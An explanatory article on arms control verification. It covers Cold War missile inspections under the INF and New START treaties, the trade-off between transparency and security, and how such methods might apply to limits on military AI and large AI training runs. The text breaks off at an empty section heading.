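# Verifying Military AI and Biological Research Agreements Between Rival States

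## What does it mean to verify an agreement between rivals?

Arms control verification is how states judge whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Its methods come mostly from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. Governments and researchers now ask whether similar methods could work for military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and for biological research that could yield weapons. Both look harder to verify than missiles because much of the equipment is dual use, meaning the same laboratory or data centre can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes.

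In a report to the United Nations (2007), experts from 16 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed to define verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party meets its obligations. They also acknowledged that, with some dual-use items, outsiders may be unable to detect a violation or to confirm that what they detected was illicit. This limit matters a good deal for AI and biology.

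People often use "verification" to refer to several different activities. Monitoring is the collection of evidence, such as photographing a base, recording a tremor or counting missiles in a shed. Verification is the whole process of collecting evidence, analysing it and judging whether a state has complied. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) places that judgement at the political level, above the analysts. Enforcement is what a state does about a violation, and it is not part of verification. In the mid-1980s, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a book on verification, and its *Introduction* observes that people usually agree fairly easily on what the evidence is but much less easily on what it means.

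A Soviet radar shows how separate these steps can be. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In the early 1980s the United States detected one being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, well away from the edge. It was fairly easy to judge that the radar broke the treaty. But it was unsuitable for directing missile defences, so the violation called for no military response, as Podvig and Woolf (2019) recount in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*. The Reagan administration still pursued the violation hard because it raised doubts about other Soviet promises. No court or agency could order the radar's removal. The treaty provided a commission where the two sides could argue, and each state decided for itself whether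 the other was complying. Moscow eventually admitted the violation.

Assurance is also different from trust. It is confidence that cheating would be detected in time, whatever the rival intends. Mistrust is the expectation that the rival will cheat if it can profit from doing so. A state can gain assurance without becoming any less mistrustful. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, argue that parties verify because they lack trust, and that verification can eventually help to build it. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* is more doubtful that verification builds trust, arguing that people tend to interpret new evidence in line with their existing suspicions.

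### The tools and their limits

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection, which it uses without the other side's help. The first missile agreements, in 1972, relied on them alone for verification. The treaties that mention these means never define them. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* explains that the United States did not want to list its secret systems and that the Soviet Union, by American accounts, did not want to legitimise listening posts in third countries. The treaties did forbid each side to interfere with these means or deliberately hide things from them. Satellites are good at counting large fixed objects such as missile silos, but they are poor at showing what is under a roof and cannot establish whether a cruise missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Intercepted radio signals from missile tests fill some of the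 gaps, but Soviet engineers began encrypting their test signals in the 1970s.

A declaration is a state's formal statement of what it has and where. It proves nothing by itself, because the state can lie, but it gives others something to check. If a state declares 40 missiles at a base, finding a 41st there is evidence of cheating. Mayhew and colleagues distinguish a correct declaration, in which everything listed is as described, from a complete one, in which nothing is missing. Iraq showed why the difference matters in 1991, when it turned out to have a secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had concentrated on declared material in declared facilities.

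In a data exchange, each side regularly gives the other lists of its missiles, launchers and their locations, so that the other can follow an item from the factory to the scrapyard. A state that falsifies its lists then has to keep years of entries consistent with one another and with satellite photographs. Secretive states find it hard to share this information. When Soviet negotiators supplied official figures during the missile talks of the 1970s, their chief delegate told his American counterpart that doing so had "repealed four hundred years of Russian history", according to SIPRI. Data exchange cannot reveal a missile that was never listed, and accurate lists of locations can also help a rival target the weapons.

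Remote sensors stay on the inspected state's territory and send back readings or store them for collection. Examples include sealed cameras in nuclear plants, radiation detectors, and unmanned stations that record earthquakes. Together with tags and seals, they help establish continuity, meaning that nobody moved anything between two visits. They cover only the places where they are installed, and the host may tamper with them. SIPRI notes that a low alarm threshold overwhelms analysts with false alarms, while a high one may miss a real violation.

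In a routine on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a declared site, often at short notice, and compare what they find with the declared data. Inspectors may also watch missiles being destroyed or keep a permanent post at the gate of a missile factory. An inspection gives strong evidence that a declaration is correct at one place on one day, but almost no evidence that it is complete. Hosts control the visit tightly. Mayhew and colleagues describe protocols that forbid anything the text does not explicitly allow.

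In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a site that another party suspects, whether or not the host declared it. This makes it the inspection tool best suited to testing whether the host's declarations are complete. But it needs a lead, such as a satellite image or an informant, and finding nothing clears at most that site. The host may have removed something before the inspectors arrived, or the lead may have pointed to the wrong building.

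Managed access is a set of rules that makes inspections tolerable by letting inspectors check one fact while the host covers or withholds unrelated secrets. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on measuring equipment with an "information barrier", which would let inspectors confirm key characteristics of weapons-grade material without seeing the sensitive readings. The barrier eases the host's fear of spying, but inspectors then have to worry that a rigged device could confirm an object that isn't what the host claims. No treaty has yet used such a system to identify warheads.

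### Adequate verification

Since no combination of tools yields certainty, somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. The classic case is the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all tests, including those underground. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviets offered three inspections a year, while the Americans asked for seven.

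Each figure was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept; as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, neither came from a seismograph. The bargaining history supports this. According to SIPRI, the United States first wanted a right to inspect any unidentified tremor, later asked for a fixed 20 visits a year, then came down to eight and then seven, with an undisclosed fallback of six. The Soviet Union moved from zero to three. American negotiators insisted throughout that the number was a technical question, while a growing number of American experts thought three would be enough to deter cheating. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, so they were further apart than a gap of four visits suggests. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

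Later American administrations called this kind of compromise "adequate" verification, meaning that the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively. Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, defended the standard by describing what he called a double bind, in which any cheating large enough to matter much would also be large enough to detect. Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator, took a similar position before the Senate in 1988 on the INF Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. He promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

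Critics reasonably replied that a rival may commit small violations to test whether anyone will object, and that a state that lets them pass has less credibility when a large one occurs. The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective", which implied a stricter standard but did not specify how much stricter.

The double bind also depends heavily on the meaning of "significant". SIPRI discusses a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosive material, which counted as adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret output above a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. One per cent of the stockpile a year was a small share, but it was enough for at least 1,000 new bombs. Brown warned that accusing a president of calling that adequate would probably make the front page of the New York Times. The threshold also changes with the size of the arsenal. Mayhew and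 colleagues observe that hiding a tenth of 4,000 warheads changes little, whereas one or two hidden warheads could be decisive in a world that had otherwise abolished them.

Daley expects the same quarrel over any limit on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. The dispute would be about how large a secret training run monitors must be able to detect, with what probability, and how soon. Engineers can estimate what each standard would cost but cannot settle which one is good enough.

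### What a sample of inspections can find

One part of the problem does reduce to arithmetic. Suppose a state declares N sites, r of which are in violation, and inspectors visit n of them chosen at random. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n sites from N. Of those selections, C(N − r, n) miss every violating site. The probability of finding at least one is therefore:

**P = 1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)**

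In a hypothetical agreement with 70 declared sites and 18 inspections, the chance of finding a single violating site is 18/70, or about 26%. If three sites are in violation, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (52 × 51 × 50)/(70 × 69 × 68), or about 60%. Cheating on a larger scale is riskier, which is a simple example of Brown's double bind. A 90% chance of detection would take 37 inspections if three sites were in violation and 63 if only one were.

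Whether 26% is too low depends on whose decision it is meant to influence. An inspecting state that wants to be sure may demand 90%, but a 30% risk of exposure might deter a government that is considering cheating. SIPRI describes both positions, with those same percentages, for underground tests and finds no objective way to choose between them. The formula also applies to 1963. However many ambiguous tremors there were, if one was a secret test, seven random visits would be seven-thirds as likely to find it as three. Real inspectors would have done better than chance by going to the most suspicious tremors first.

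The calculation assumes that inspectors will recognise a violation at any site they visit, and that the host cannot clean up before they arrive. Its larger weakness is that N counts only declared sites. If the prohibited work goes on at a 71st site that the state never listed, routine inspections could cover all 70 declared sites and still have no chance of finding it. Only methods that can cover undeclared sites, such as satellites, informants and challenge inspections, offer a chance of finding it.

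Random sampling does not eliminate mistrust either, even for items on the list. SIPRI considers a scheme in which an agreed number of mobile missiles move among a much larger number of shelters, and the owner opens a random selection of shelters for the other side's satellites to observe. The resulting count can be statistically consistent with both compliance and cheating, so an analyst who already expects one of them can take the count as confirmation.

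In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements by their degree of oversight and found that nearly 40% had none. They did this quickly, in a two-day research sprint, but the main agreements on missiles, biology and military AI clearly differ in how much oversight they have.

| Agreement | What it limits | Provision for verification |
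|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Construction of new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | National technical means only |
| INF Treaty (1987, ended 2019) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means and on-site inspection |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads a side | National technical means, data exchange, inspections and monitoring of missile plants |
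| New START (2010, expired February 2026) | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads a side | National technical means, data exchange, notifications and on-site inspection |
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention, or BWC (in force 1975) | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | No inspectors; parties undertake to consult one another |
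| US–China statement on human control (2024) | No binding limit; affirms that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | None |

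## Why do rivals refuse inspections that could reassure them?

Arms control agreements are uncommon, and agreements that admit inspectors are even rarer. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. This broad count includes terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

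*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse inspections because inspectors learn more than whether the host is complying. A team that checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. This conflict between proving compliance and hiding weaknesses from a rival is the transparency–security trade-off. The paper considers the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that means to comply could open its bases and factories, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

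### Deals without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman model the argument as a bargaining game. State A monitors, and state B may try to arm in secret. In each period, they divide disputed benefits worth 1 in total. Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A gives B a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and the two go back to arming or fighting.

Without inspectors, A has only its national technical means and its spies. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal of this kind is possible if, and only if:

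**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]**

- δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work gives B its new weapons.
- τ is the chance that A detects the work in that period.
- k is what the work costs B.
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once newly armed, which also determines how much it could demand in bargaining.
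- V is what B gets if A catches it and the deal collapses.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together gain from keeping the deal.

The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. S is the most that A could offer as a reward for compliance, since A would abandon a deal that required more. B loses the reward if its work succeeds, because everyone then learns of the new weapons, or if the work fails and A detects it. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success multiplied by the benefit, minus the cost of the work. A deal is possible when the risk is at least as large as the temptation.

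Suppose, for illustration, that δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, W − V = 3 and S = 1. The temptation is then −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 3, or 0.22. If τ, A's chance of detecting the work in any period, is 5%, B's expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) × 1, or about 0.13. The loss is smaller than the temptation, so B would cheat. A knows this, so there is no deal. The loss equals the temptation when τ is about 0.16, and the deal holds above that.

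B would probably have to run this 16% risk many times. If B kept working until either it succeeded or A caught it, A would catch it first about 59% of the time, compared with 31% when τ is 0.05.

The required chance of detection rises steeply if B can arm quickly. Doubling λ to 0.2, with everything else unchanged, raises the required chance to 0.43. It also rises with the military value of cheating, so a ban on nuclear weapons would need closer monitoring than a cap of a hundred weapons.

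### What inspectors give away

Inspectors raise τ. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspectors learned only whether B was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong B's temptation. So in their model, mistrust alone cannot prevent an agreement.

The difficulty comes from everything else the inspectors learn. Let X stand for what A could expect from attacking or out-arming B while B is open to inspection. A deal with inspectors must then also satisfy this condition:

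**1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)**

The right-hand side is the value of everything the two states have to divide, now and in the future. The left-hand side is the sum of what each could get by openly breaking the deal. A could exploit what its inspectors had learned, while B could expel them and start to arm. The 1 at the start is the current period's benefits, which the states will already have divided. If the left-hand side exceeds the right-hand side, no way of sharing the benefits will keep both states in the deal.

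In the invented example, the total is 10. Suppose that conflict without a deal would leave A with 8.5 and B with 0.5 and destroy the remaining 1, and that a newly armed B could expect 3.5. If the inspectors reveal nothing useful to A, X stays at 8.5 and the left-hand side is 9.32, so this condition holds. If their reports help A target B's forces and X rises to 9.4, the left-hand side is 10.13 and the deal fails. The chance of detection does not appear in this condition, so the deal would fail even if the inspectors caught every violation.

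Smaller leaks do damage too. Suppose X rises only to 9, and B's expected result from conflict falls to 0.4. The left-hand side is then 9.77, so B can still safely admit the inspectors. But conflict has become more attractive to A, which shrinks the surplus from 1 to 0.6. Because the inspections leaked information, the detection chance needed to deter B rises from 0.16 to 0.36.

In the model, each state knows what the other has at stake. Real governments often lack this knowledge. For example, American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons, when much of it protected Saddam Hussein's own security.

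### Warships, armies and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 restricted the ships' size, guns and total tonnage without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work and rivals had time to respond. In 1932 the British Admiralty called inspection of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary". It accepted that a small excess in tonnage might escape notice, but expected to detect a large one.

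Armies and air forces were much harder to watch from outside. Conscription gave governments trained reserves they could call up quickly, and factories that made civil aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked limits on both armies and air forces. The Allies had supervised German disarmament closely after 1919, and even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted that it worked.

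Britain refused similar inspections at home because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France saw how little Britain had, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials also worried that Japanese inspectors might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

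The CIA had the same concern in 1951, when it assessed what each side would learn by accident from inspecting the other's forces. It recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though it saw no way other than inspection to be sure of Soviet compliance.

Coe and Vaynman then compare two attempts to limit long-range missiles. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers with extensive inspections. Moscow refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, so Washington dropped the demand for inspectors and the two sides signed SALT I. The agreement capped launchers instead of missiles because satellites could see launchers but not the missiles inside them.

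This comparison is imperfect because Moscow had good reason to refuse even if inspections had done it no harm. The Soviet Union had fewer missiles than the United States in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it behind, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge.

The INF negotiations of the 1980s are stronger evidence, because American officials came to reject their own proposal. They had asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", then considered what Soviet inspectors might see in return, including stealth technology. People in Washington nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it could have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections. The two governments reached agreement in 1987 only after narrowing inspectors' access.

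According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure does not measure how much of that spending better inspections could have prevented.

An independent inspectorate could in principle ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complies. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026), written in a short research sprint, found that international bodies play a disproportionately large role in inspections between adversaries. But both sides must believe that the inspectorate is impartial and that the rival's spies have not infiltrated it.

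### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes technologies along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, states need more monitoring to detect a violation. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors are more likely to come across secrets unrelated to the agreement.

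Whether outsiders can tell what a technology is for is a separate question from how many other secrets an inspection would expose. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders cannot easily tell its purpose. But nuclear plants stand largely apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. This helps to explain why many states accept nuclear inspections. Warships are easy to recognise, but shipyards are full of other secrets, so the naval treaties relied on observation from outside.

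Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". They put five of the 24 technologies they examined in this zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since the 1950s and space technology since 1970. The only significant agreement they found covering any of these five was the BWC, which has no inspectors.

Poor relations cannot easily explain why American and Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79 and again in 1987–89, because the two governments signed the SALT II missile treaty in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. American officials thought a ban would need on-site inspection but would not accept what inspectors might learn. However, the Reagan administration also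 wanted missile defences, which gave it another reason to avoid limits on weapons in space.

The classification has its own weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe themselves graded each technology as either high or low, and they found only two cases that were both easy to distinguish and little integrated. They did not grade autonomous weapons or AI data centres separately, but much the same reasoning applies to them.

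| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How integrated is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Yes, since about 1970, when missile silos came to look quite different from space-launch sites | Little; they have a few specialised uses |
| Biology | Rarely; the same fermenter can make vaccines or a biological agent | Deeply, in medicine, farming and industry |
| Autonomous weapons | Rarely; the same drone can fly under human or software control | Deeply; drones and AI software have many military and commercial uses |
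| AI data centres | The building is easy to find, but its appearance does not reveal what the chips are computing | Deeply; one cluster may serve businesses, researchers and intelligence agencies |

Autonomous weapons are particularly hard to inspect because inspectors would need to check their software. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts this with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring its radiation. No comparable measurement shows what an AI model will do. Several arms makers work with commercial AI companies, including Anduril with OpenAI and Lockheed Martin with Meta, so inspecting a weapon could also expose the AI company's technology.

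Data centres are more promising than their place in the table suggests. Daley puts large-scale AI computing between missiles and biology, because a cluster of thousands of advanced chips needs a great deal of power and cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain. The difficulty of inspection also depends heavily on what an agreement limits. Inspectors would have to find out what each training run was for if only military runs were banned, but would only need to know its size if the agreement limited every run above a certain size.

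Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option from the interwar period. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody would have had to tell the two apart. The ban would have cost their economies a great deal, and a strict limit on compute would raise the same objection.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, rejects the whole approach. NIPP (2026) argues that states cannot count and cap AI like a weapon because it is a general-purpose capability. It also expects the United States to obey any limits while China evades them, as Germany did after Versailles. The first objection is serious for limits on AI in general, but weaker against a limit on large training runs, which leave physical traces. The German comparison also supports NIPP less than it seems to, because British and French officials thought supervision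 worked while inspectors were in Germany, and the British worried about what would happen as it was withdrawn. That suggests a closed rival needs close monitoring, not that monitoring must fail.

### Politics at home and doubts about the rival

Some researchers think rivals refuse inspections more because of politics than to protect secrets. Gallagher's (1990) study of nuclear test-ban talks, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that people who do not want an agreement use verification to block it. They can always ask for more certainty than any system offers. Daley gives an example from the same talks. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique was real, but the science did not determine how much weight to give it. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions in which it would work best, while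 supporters stressed how difficult it would be.

Coe and Vaynman reply that these domestic quarrels persist because of the trade-off. If inspections were harmless, a government could agree to as much monitoring as its most sceptical faction wanted, and that faction would have no reason to object. This argument is persuasive for sceptics who fear cheating, but not for people who dislike the limit itself. Gallagher notes that the Reagan administration announced that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. Coe and Vaynman also report that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse.

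In 1987 Soviet negotiators stopped refusing inspections and offered access inside missile factories, while the American proposal would have kept inspectors at the gates. This supports both explanations: some of the earlier American demands had been for show, as Gallagher's account would suggest, and American officials feared exposure once Soviet inspectors might actually arrive.

The Soviet change of mind is more difficult to explain in purely military terms. At a Politburo meeting in 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that secrecy was protecting the generals' reputation more than the country's security. The harm from openness (X in the model) therefore depends partly on a political judgement about whose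 secrets deserve protection. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) makes a similar point, and warns that domestic pressure for more transparency than an agreement needs can cause the agreement to fail.

Rivals may also have no deal because their leaders are not looking for one. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that today's great powers see little harm in having no agreement, and that each fears its rival will demand concessions if it seems eager for one. In the model, this means a small S. Halving S in the invented example raises the required chance of detection from 0.16 to 0.43, so lack of interest can make a workable monitoring system look inadequate.

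Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty about a rival can make agreement more likely. A government that is 90% sure its rival will cheat sees no point in negotiating. If a new leader or public unrest in the rival state lowers that estimate to nearer 50%, a deal may be worth trying if it includes intrusive monitoring, which Vaynman calls "risking". Friendly states that become less sure of each other may instead "hedge" by replacing an informal understanding with a formal agreement and a modest exchange of information.

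In an earlier doctoral thesis, Vaynman (2014) tested the idea on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Agreements were more likely when there was a leadership change or public unrest, even after controlling for other influences, and the effect on monitoring depended on the states' past relations. The evidence is useful because it covers far more than the Cold War. But it is a correlation, and upheaval may coincide with other changes that make a government more willing to negotiate.

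The uncertainty and trade-off explanations conflict most directly over the INF Treaty. Coe and Vaynman attribute the treaty to safer inspection procedures and a new assessment of the risks. Vaynman's book emphasises each side's doubts about the other. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were trying to work out how the Iran–Contra scandal had affected Reagan's position, and in September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. The procedures, the risk assessment and the doubts all changed within about three years, so the treaty alone cannot show which mattered most.

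The wider record gives a little support to the trade-off as an explanation. It can account for why states limited battleships but not aircraft, or missiles but not anti-satellite weapons, which a change of leader cannot easily explain. The trade-off explains less well why negotiations succeed in one year rather than another, since the physical features of a weapon usually change slowly. Domestic politics and doubts about the rival seem more useful for explaining the timing.

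### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better technology might ease the trade-off by letting states learn more while intruding less, but Daley warns that it could also make matters worse. Daley's example is a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare all AI training runs above a certain size and allow them to be monitored.

Even if a data centre reports only its total chip use, an analyst could combine those reports with satellite images, power consumption data, job advertisements and scientific publications. Together they might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly the state could mobilise its computing power in a crisis. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from data its rival has stored.

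Daley describes a loop in which the inspected state hands over less data because it fears what inspectors could infer from it. The missing data leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand a stricter standard of verification. That standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitoring system can therefore make agreement harder to reach.

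Better analysis raises the chance of detecting cheating, but it also increases what the inspecting state can learn about everything else. The net effect depends on which grows faster, which Daley does not measure. The satellites of the 1970s made agreement easier because they improved detection without requiring the other side to open its facilities. The warning applies most strongly to data that a state hands over under an agreement, because the state can refuse to supply it.

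Daley's main remedy is what he calls "filterability". A monitoring system should separate the fact inspectors need, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit, from the secrets around it. The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Before relying on such a system, the parties would test how much it leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley regards the approach as unproven for large-scale AI computing against a determined state. No such safeguard could control what an intelligence agency infers from its own sources.

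## How did Washington and Moscow check each other's missiles?

The INF Treaty gave American and Soviet officers their first regular access to each other's missile bases. It took effect on 1 June 1988 and required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km within three years. The Soviet Union had 1,846 of them and the United States had 846.

Both governments had declared their missiles, launchers and sites in a document attached to the treaty, and the inspectors' first job was to check it. From 1 July 1988, teams of up to ten people had 60 days to visit the declared sites. A team flew to a fixed point of entry, such as Moscow or Washington, and only after landing named the site it wanted to see. Its hosts had nine hours to get it there, which left little time to hide anything as large as a missile. The inspection could last up to 24 hours. In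 those 60 days American teams carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items covered by the treaty.

The inspectors also needed a reliable way to recognise each type of missile. An American team visited six Soviet sites, chose one missile of each type at random, and measured and weighed it. A Soviet team did the same with the American missiles. Later teams compared what they found with these measurements.

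Inspectors then watched each side destroy its missiles. Soviet crews blew up many of theirs, while American crews burned out the rocket motors on the ground. For the first six months, the treaty also let each side destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, and the Soviet Union disposed of 72 of its SS-20s this way. The last SS-20s were gone by May 1991.

This was strong evidence that the declared missiles no longer existed. But the treaty did not cover their nuclear explosives, which each country could remove and keep. Mayhew and colleagues explain that negotiators focused on missiles, submarines and bombers because a warhead in storage could not be used in a surprise attack.

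When INF Treaty inspections ended in 2001, the American envoy said that the United States had conducted 540 and the other parties 311 (International Information Programs, *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections*, 2001). The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), issued five days earlier, gives 851 American inspections and 540 by the other side. The fact sheet probably mislabelled the combined total as the American one, since 540 and 311 add up to 851.

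### Watching the factory gate

Destroying missiles would have achieved little if a factory could secretly replace them. The Americans worried most about a plant at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 km from Moscow. It had assembled the SS-20, a banned missile with three warheads, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars, but the SS-25's second stage was longer, at 3.07 metres compared with 2.87 metres for the SS-20's.

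*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) describes how the negotiators used this 20-centimetre difference. Up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the plant and watch its exits around the clock for up to 13 years, but they could not go inside. They patrolled the 4.7 km perimeter and measured railcars large enough to carry a banned missile. An X-ray machine called CargoScan would then measure the second stage through the canister. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a canister and have it opened.

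CargoScan was not ready until early 1990, and it soon caused a crisis. The Soviets had objections about X-ray safety, operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. On 1 March they declared that a missile was leaving the plant, but would not let the Americans scan it. The railcar sat under American observation for eight days before the Soviets took it away. They opened its canister for the inspectors, but two more missiles then left without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. The experts agreed on changes to the procedures in five days, and the scanner was working by the end of March.

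Until then, the eight canister openings a year were the best safeguard against a hidden SS-20. Suppose 80 canisters left the plant in a year. If one held an SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10% chance of finding it. The chance of finding at least one would be 42% with five SS-20s and 91% with 20. So the Soviet Union might have hidden a single extra missile, which would hardly have mattered militarily, but probably not a substantial new force.

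Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. The plant still made other motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Soviets chose not to install an X-ray machine and checked large cargoes with a measuring tape and a fixed rod.

### One warhead or three

The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and the Americans worried that an SS-25 canister in the field might hold an SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors could check without opening every canister.

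Nuclear warheads give off fast neutrons, some of which pass through the wall of a missile's canister. The SS-25 had one warhead and the SS-20 had three, so a detector outside the canister recorded a different pattern for each. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both types at Soviet bases, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. On later visits, inspectors compared each canister's reading with this benchmark. If the reading differed by no more than 50%, the missile counted as permitted. If it differed by more, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one canister opened at random, whatever the readings showed.

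The margin could be wide because the test only had to distinguish one warhead from three. For the same reason, inspectors did not need to learn how the warhead worked, which made the test an early form of managed access. An SS-20 refitted with a single warhead might have passed, but inspectors had some chance of finding it through the random opening.

### Following a New START inspection

START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers. It assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, whether or not every missile carried that many. Under this rule, the United States had more than 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, while the Pentagon put the true number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads actually on each missile. Each side could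 make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to other sites, such as those storing spare missiles.

American inspectors visiting a Russian missile base started with the figures Russia had declared. Twice a year, Russia supplied a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with a unique identifying number for every missile. In March 2022, it declared 1,474 warheads on 526 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Russia also notified the United States when items moved or changed status.

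The United States gave a little more than a day's notice that a team was coming, and the team named the base after landing in Russia. The base then had to restrict the movement of its missiles until the inspectors arrived. The hosts told the inspectors how many missiles were present and how many warheads each carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check.

Russian technicians exposed the front of that missile but kept the warheads covered to hide their design. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the declared number. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector, as Sandia National Laboratories' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* describes. Both sides then signed a report, and a joint commission dealt with any dispute they could not settle on site.

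A cover that hides a warhead's design might also hide an extra warhead. This was already a concern under START I. A text published by the U.S. Department of Defense shows that inspectors began taking additional measurements of the cover used on the SS-25 after a demonstration at a Russian base in February 2006.

By spring 2020 the two countries had carried out 328 New START inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to State Department figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. The notifications averaged about six a day, and the two sides had used almost all the inspections the treaty allowed.

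### What the inspectors could miss

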